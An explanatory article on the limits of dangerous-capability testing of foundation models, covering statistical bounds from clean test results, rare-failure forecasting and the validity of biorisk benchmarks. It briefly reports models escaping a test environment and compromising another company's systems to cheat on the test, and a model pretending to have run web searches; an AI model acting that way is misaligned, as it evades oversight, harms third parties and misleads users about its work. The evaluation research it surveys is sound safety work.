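# Why benchmarks cannot measure every dangerous capability of a foundation model

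## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what would an exhaustive one have to show?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that has many uses, including some its makers did not plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can draft a letter, debug a program or break into a computer network. Developers don't program these abilities individually, so they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what protections.

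Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers give to every model in the same way and score by the same rule. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cover knowledge a malicious actor might want. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, which several large developers set up, lists it among the benchmarks in common use. Benchmarks are fairly quick to run and make models easy to compare.

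Red teaming takes longer. It is an open-ended search for harmful abilities or weak safeguards, in which people or machines adapt their approach to what the model does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that red teamers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 to find out, among other things, whether it could purchase certain chemical compounds.

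A capability is dangerous when it brings a particular actor, or the model itself, materially closer to a specified harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An impressive skill does not necessarily meet that definition. A model that can explain uranium enrichment barely moves a novice towards a nuclear weapon, because it supplies no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has the plant and the scientists.

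Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on them directly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes trials on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for trying attacks safely). It had stronger security controls than an earlier AISI range and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

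AISI ran these trials with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help it could otherwise give, such as training it to refuse or using a filter to block a reply before the user sees it. The Zero Energy result therefore shows what the two models can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

### Ability, compliance and safeguards

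It is easy to confuse what a model can do with what it will do when asked, or with how well its safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a tester asks a model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and the model declines. The tester has learned how the model responds to that request, but not whether it could have written the exploit or whether a tenth, reworded request would have worked. A tester who marks the refusal as a failed task and treats the score as a measure of ability underestimates what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum counts separating "capability limitations from safety refusals" among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate.

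Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, separately assessed the hazardous knowledge, defences and responses to harmful requests of twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They estimated each model's knowledge from four-choice questions and measured its defence with an automated red-team agent that pressed the model over many turns and adapted to its replies. They then gave the models a separate set of harmful requests, recorded how often each one complied, and scored how usable the content was when it did.

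Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and the models with the strongest defences did not produce less usable content when those defences failed. Across models, the correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ran from about 0.33 to 0.56, though these figures are rough because there were only twelve models. The automated judge also scored about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to rank models, not to state absolute risk. Even so, the rankings give a regulator good reason not to treat a knowledge benchmark as a measure of a product's safety, or a refusal rate as a measure of the underlying model's knowledge.

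A model is misaligned when it does not behave as its developers and users intended, for instance when it does harm that nobody requested. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a criminal. It can also be both dangerous and misaligned. Musheno's example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

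### "There exists" against "for all"

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes an ability, but failing it is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks that ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes it as common knowledge in AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability.

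Much of the reason is plain logic. Write $S(t, e, c)$ for the statement that a model succeeds at task $t$, with elicitation method $e$, in setting $c$. The tasks are all those that would materially help to cause the harm in question. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. The setting includes the other software, people and models that the model works with. To say that the dangerous capability is present is to say that at least one combination works:

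$$\exists\, t, e, c:\; S(t, e, c)$$

To say that it is absent is to say that every combination fails:

$$\forall\, t, e, c:\; \neg S(t, e, c)$$

A single success proves the "there exists" claim, but each failure rules out only the combination that was tested. If the model would have succeeded at a combination that nobody tried, it has a latent capability, meaning an ability it did not show under the conditions of the test.

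A set of tests is exhaustive for a dangerous capability when a clean result on all of them justifies the "for all" claim, even if they do not cover every combination. Engineers can certify a beam without trying every possible load because they have a theory that predicts how it will behave under the loads they did not try. Testers of foundation models would need either a complete list of combinations or a similar theory, and they have neither. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet quantified reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

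An exhaustive test would have to cover every route to harm and every method of drawing out a model's capabilities, and both lists are open-ended. Testers write tasks from threat models, which are detailed accounts of how harm might come about. Shevlane and colleagues concede that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible route, especially for highly capable models that could find their own. Methods of drawing out capabilities also keep improving after a model is finished. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, could significantly raise its performance. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when testers have found the best method.

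A model's setting can also change after testing, since it may one day use newer models as tools. It can also learn from material a user gives it, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing parts during use.

A success proves that the model can do the task in the test, but whether that makes it dangerous depends on how closely the task resembles what someone would have to do to cause real harm. If a model answers 60 per cent of the questions in a cybersecurity set correctly, testers can expect a similar score on further questions from the same set, but the problems in a real attack do not come from that set. Zero Energy is better evidence of danger than any quiz because the models carried out an attack from start to finish, although on a simulated network.

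The "for all" standard may seem absurd, since no one demands it of cars or medicines. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree when the concern is human misuse, where $e$ need only cover the methods that some attacker could use. If testers are better than attackers at eliciting abilities, perhaps because they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, their failure to elicit an ability is some evidence that attackers would fail too.

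Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state's specialists. If anyone publishes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers have essentially the same access as testers. Barnett and Thiergart judged it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or brought out too little of what models could do. The narrower standard doesn't help with a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

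Another way to relax the standard is to accept a low rate of harmful behaviour instead of none. Whether a model meets that standard is a statistical question, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test that finds no harmful behaviour can support the claim that the rate is low.

### Why developers need to show absence

Developers use these tests to rule out dangerous capabilities as well as to find them. Several have published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has said it will add protections or hold a model back. A developer that places a model below a threshold is claiming to have established an upper bound, meaning that it has good reason to believe the model's ability is no greater than a stated level.

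Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place first. Anthropic (2026) has since replaced that text with a third version. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model avoids that condition only if someone concludes that it falls short of High. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as rules that build on frameworks of this kind.

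In practice developers replace the "for all" claim with something smaller. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it poses no greater risk.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon.
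- A threat simulation has people attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the harmful process, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model raises their success.

Each of these methods depends on an assumption. For a relative assessment, it is that general benchmark scores track dangerous ability. For a bottleneck assessment, it is that the experts chose the right bottleneck, and for a simulation, that the simulated route resembles the one an attacker would take. If the assumption holds, a clean result limits how dangerous the model can be, but a clean result is not evidence that the assumption holds.

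A developer who releases a model with safeguards still has to argue that the safeguards stop all harmful requests, or enough of them, which is another claim about every request an attacker might try.

Developers have already failed to establish upper bounds on their models' dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which was then unreleased. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor OpenAI claimed that anyone had demonstrated the full danger. What a developer should do in that position is a question for its framework and for regulators.

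### From the first proposals to the "evaluation gap"

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, set out the case for these tests in May 2023. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere).

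As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Using the same rule to call a model safe requires an upper bound on its abilities, which they acknowledged is difficult to establish. They called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient" and warned that too much faith in the results could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models.

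In 2024, Phuong and colleagues turned the proposal into a set of tests and ran them on Google's Gemini 1.0 models. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, the areas they covered included persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself).

Governments have since set up institutions for such testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies, including the EU, India and Singapore. The "gap" in its title is Bengio and colleagues' term for the difference between how models perform in tests before deployment and how they behave in the real world. More than a hundred experts contributed to their report, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated its advisory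 panel.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to assess. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Second, benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. Third, testers cannot anticipate before deployment every way a model might fail, because it has too many possible uses.

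The evaluation gap includes more than the difficulty of proving that a capability is absent, since a shortcut can make a model look more able than it is. But testers cannot anticipate every case, which is the "for all" problem in practice, and replacing fixed questions with an open search does not solve it. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited, so a search that finds no risk does not imply that the risk is low.

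## Can a clean test result show that a dangerous ability is absent?

A clean test result can put an upper bound on how often a model produces harmful output, as long as the test prompts resemble the requests the model will later receive. It can't show that the model is unable to produce that output. When failures are rare, this bound is often too loose to be reassuring.

### How little of the space a test covers

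Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token sequences. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give this count for the model's possible replies in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but it also applies to prompts.

Almost all of those sequences are gibberish. Suppose only one in $10^{20}$ makes sense as a request. That leaves $10^{27}$ prompts, and a laboratory that tried a billion of them every second would need about 30 billion years to get through them all, more than twice the age of the universe. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens.

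A single harmless answer does not show that a model will always respond safely to a prompt, because models usually choose each token partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT to five fairly small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When each model gave only its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, the two models clearly differed. Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent. These later figures may be somewhat high, because an automated judge scored the answers and even a very accurate judge will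 wrongly flag a few in 10,000.

A test can be informative even if it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A pollster can learn a good deal about fifty million voters by asking a thousand chosen at random, because the precision of a random sample depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on the population's. The same is true of a few hundred test prompts if they are a random sample of the requests that matter and there are enough of them for the failures in question to turn up.

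### What zero failures can rule out

Let $p$ be the model's failure rate, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen relevant request leads to harmful output. The chance that one request does not is $1-p$. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells the tester nothing about the next, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

When the model does have the harmful behaviour, a clean result is a false certification, and this formula gives its probability.

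To turn a clean result into an upper bound on $p$, statisticians usually rule out any rate at which a clean result would have been less than 5 per cent likely. The bound is the rate at which the probability is exactly 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule because some were claiming zero deaths or complications from new endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

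The 95 per cent confidence attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would come back clean less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular model's true rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. Zero harmful outputs in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174 requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass the same test 59.4 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 94.9 per cent of the time. The table gives Kaur's false-certification figures for several test sizes, with the number of failures to expect in a million relevant requests.

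| True failure rate | Expected failures per million requests | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Passes 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model as safe below 5 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts if the model fails on one prompt in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it fails on one in 10,000. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

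The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation, assuming that requests are independent and conditions stay fixed. So a model that had a 95 per cent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench would still produce about 100 harmful outputs in a million relevant requests. Most chatbot requests have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so a million dangerous ones might take a long time to arrive. The count also depends on the definition of failure. The same paper repeats its estimates under a strict definition, which counts only harmful replies, and under looser ones that add any failure to refuse, or even gibberish. A hundred failures under the loosest definition might include very few that could hurt anyone.

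### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether a model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. Kaur chose this gap because a halving of the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the worse rate divided by its probability under the better one. With 520 prompts it is

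$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A perfect score is only weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. An evaluator who started at 50 per cent therefore ends at about 43.5 per cent.

As failures become rarer, the ratio moves closer to 1. Write $p$ for the worse rate and $rp$ for the better one, so that $r = 0.5$ when the better model fails half as often. For small rates,

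$$\ln \Lambda \approx -n\,p\,(1-r)$$

At a tenth of the failure rate, a clean result from the same number of prompts carries a tenth of the evidence.

Kaur then works backwards. Fix the largest number of trials that anyone can afford, $N$, and the factor $\tau$ to which a clean result must cut the odds. The formula then gives the lowest failure rate at which a benchmark can do the job:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

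If a clean result only has to halve the odds, then with 100,000 independent trials and $r = 0.5$, $p_{\min}$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 72,000. If failures are rarer than that, no fixed benchmark within the budget can provide that much evidence.

A regulator would probably want a clean result to do more than halve the odds that a model is unsafe. If the regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean result would have to cut the odds to one in 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000. The last figure is nearly the whole budget.

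The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about cost and is open to challenge. It seems high where a biologist has to read every answer. Where software does the grading, developers can already exceed it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. But ten times as many trials lower the boundary only by a factor of ten. Kaur doesn't claim to know which dangers lie below it, since nobody has good figures for how often models produce, say, usable help with a biological weapon. Kaur claims only that if a harm is that rare, larger benchmarks won't settle whether a model is safe, and some other kind of evidence will be needed.

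Safety benchmarks work well for common harms, and Kaur's main aim is to rebut the view that they are close to worthless. If a model insults its users once in every hundred conversations, a few hundred prompts will almost certainly reveal it. At that failure rate, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model has the fault, 299 bring the chance of false certification below 5 per cent, and 458 cut the odds tenfold. AdvBench has enough prompts for all three, and would take an evaluator who started at 50 per cent to near 7 per cent.

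At a failure rate of one in 100, a clean result is even stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 requests, so a single failure is also fairly good news. Below a rate of about one in 750, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and at one in 10,000 it is roughly 26 times as strong.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder than putting an upper limit on either one's failure rate. Kaur finds that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6 per cent. A developer could therefore use AdvBench to argue that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time, but should be wary of citing it as proof of improvement.

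The answer also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing, even if they tried to assume nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper in Bayesian statistics, warns that different "noninformative" priors, or starting beliefs, can give conflicting advice after a run of zeros. For example, after zero failures in 520 trials, an evaluator who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.19 per cent, or 1,900 failures per million requests. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, the expected rate is about half that. An evaluator who cautiously uses the 95 per cent upper bound instead gets 5,700 per million. The paper argues that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and that people should state what they already know. For a new model, that might include how often its predecessor failed.

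### Repetitive prompts and unrealistic ones

All of these calculations assume independent trials, and benchmark prompts seldom are. Their writers often start from a limited number of templates and produce many variations on each. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little. Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect":

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

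Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family, $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would carry about the same information. For a 520-prompt benchmark with families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 153. The rule of three would then give a bound of about 2 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly, but clustering always makes a false clean result more likely.

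Readers can't always make the correction from published results. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number that were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

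Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark that includes only one version of each request might happen to use the wording least likely to produce a harmful answer.

More importantly, a bound applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. Suppose a model fails only on requests written in a particular dialect, and the benchmark has none. The result will stay clean however large the benchmark grows, while users who write in that dialect see failures every day. To apply a bound to real use, a tester has to assume that test prompts resemble real requests in the features that make the model fail.

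Kaur compared the wording and meaning of prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with each other and with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but only about 0.06 against the real queries. This gap is limited evidence that benchmark prompts differ from real attacks, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, while designers of adversarial benchmarks try to imitate attackers. Their prompts could be far from everyday chat and still close to real attacks. This is hard to check, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

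One remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check whether the test results had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

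The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live product closely enough. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a standard OpenAI test made of prompts on which earlier models had failed. But across all 20 categories, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, because many of the rates changed little.

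Realistic prompts can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 per cent). Past conversations also can't include the new uses that a more capable model will attract, where a new danger might well appear.

### A low failure rate is not a missing ability

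So far $p$ has been a rate of harmful output, which can be low because the model refuses rather than because it lacks the ability. Kaur therefore treats ability as a separate question, asking whether the model can produce the output under some method of elicitation or can't under any. A clean benchmark result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these two possibilities, however many prompts the benchmark includes, because a model that has the ability but rarely shows it would be almost as likely to pass as one that lacks it. But if the test wrongly reports success one time in 100, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. A failure would also be informative if the method nearly always drew out an ability that was there, and Kaur extends the calculation to red-team campaigns on that basis, though an ordinary list of prompts is rarely that thorough.

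Even when a test captures a model's best performance, a low success rate can be enough for an attacker. If a model writes a working exploit for a certain piece of software once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 520 attempts would miss this 59 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, an attacker who can automatically check whether each exploit works has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success after 3,000 attempts. Repeated attempts help much less with a biological protocol, where checking a single answer could take weeks in a laboratory and most people couldn't pick the one good answer out of thousands. How rare a success has to be before it stops mattering therefore depends on how easily an attacker can recognise it.

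### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A clean test can still help predict dangerous behavior because it contains more information than its score. Two prompts may each draw a refusal when tried once, even if one would produce harmful output once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measure this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and use it to predict failures that a test was too small to catch.

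Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers, or can sometimes compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and most of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows.

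They first convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for a wide class of distributions the top end follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they look for the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which means setting $S = 1/n$:

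$$\psi_n \approx -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the forecast rises with $n$. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from $-6$ to $-4$, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of about $-2.7$, or one chance in 460, and the worst of 100,000 will have about one chance in 60. A tester who saw 1,000 refusals in 1,000 trials could therefore predict that a much larger deployment will include a query that fairly often gets past the model's refusals.

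Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. Some of the misses were much larger, since the average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

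Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

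The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, and that the straight line continues well past the last data point. Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, which they call only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but they couldn't afford to test that.

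Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the inputs to such forecasts with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and then reduce the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would need ten to twenty times as many samples. They then applied extreme value theory to these estimates and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on queries the method hadn't seen. This partly answers the objection that Jones and colleagues mostly forecast stand-ins for harm.

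Yang and colleagues extended the same idea to events as rare as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could work out independently, so they could check their answers. They used two small models, one of them GPT-2 Small, and simple events such as whether certain tokens appear in the reply. Their method also holds the prompt fixed. A developer can use it to estimate how often one prompt will produce a bad reply, but still has to know which prompt to worry about.

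The forecasts did badly in their most direct test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to user prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is very different from help with a weapon, and these were open models smaller than the leading commercial ones. But the prompts came from real people, whereas Jones and colleagues had a model generate theirs from a single instruction, which probably made the generated prompts more uniform and easier to forecast.

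Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance variation in the top few scores usually pushes the forecast too high. If the scores don't follow a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. And if real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test, the forecast will be too low, possibly by a lot. Their example is a prompt that makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request and appears once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed.

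They propose changing the model. During further training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment results from the test results, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tried this in a game where the model must never reveal a password, and where the small test usually missed the few unusually effective attacks. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became far less likely. On the WildChat prompts, they used a gentler version that changes the model as little as possible, and the error fell by a factor of about three. They tested the trained models only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so a model could still fail badly on a kind of request that nobody had thought to include.

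## Do benchmark scores measure the danger they stand for?

A benchmark with thousands of carefully scored questions can still be a poor guide to danger, because the questions may test something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers intend. A written driving exam, for example, has good construct validity as a test of whether people know the rules of the road, but very little as a test of whether they can park.

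The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) analysed safety benchmarks question by question and found that models' scores on one of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. Models that reasoned better tended to score worse, because a refusal or a wrong answer counts as the desired response.

Evaluators who use WMDP to look for dangerous knowledge treat correct answers as a warning sign, but a new model may score higher than an old one just because it reasons better, without having learned anything new about weapons. Better reasoning might still make the model more useful to an attacker, but evaluators could have got much the same warning from a general reasoning test.

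The most complete evidence on whether benchmark scores reflect danger comes from biology, where researchers have tested both models and people using them. A novice who wanted to make a biological weapon would need to understand the science, turn it into a workable protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and carry it out by hand. They would also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Most benchmarks cover only understanding of the science.

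### What the biology questions ask

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked into how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. They found no public information on whether four of them had run any such tests. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

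WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, so they had no particular need to imitate laboratory work. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz. A model could do well on them by learning from textbooks that an attacker can also read.

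FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to find out whether models would make useful research assistants. Its multiple-choice questions involve reading scientific figures, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. For some questions, the writers inserted errors into published protocols, and the model has to spot them. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

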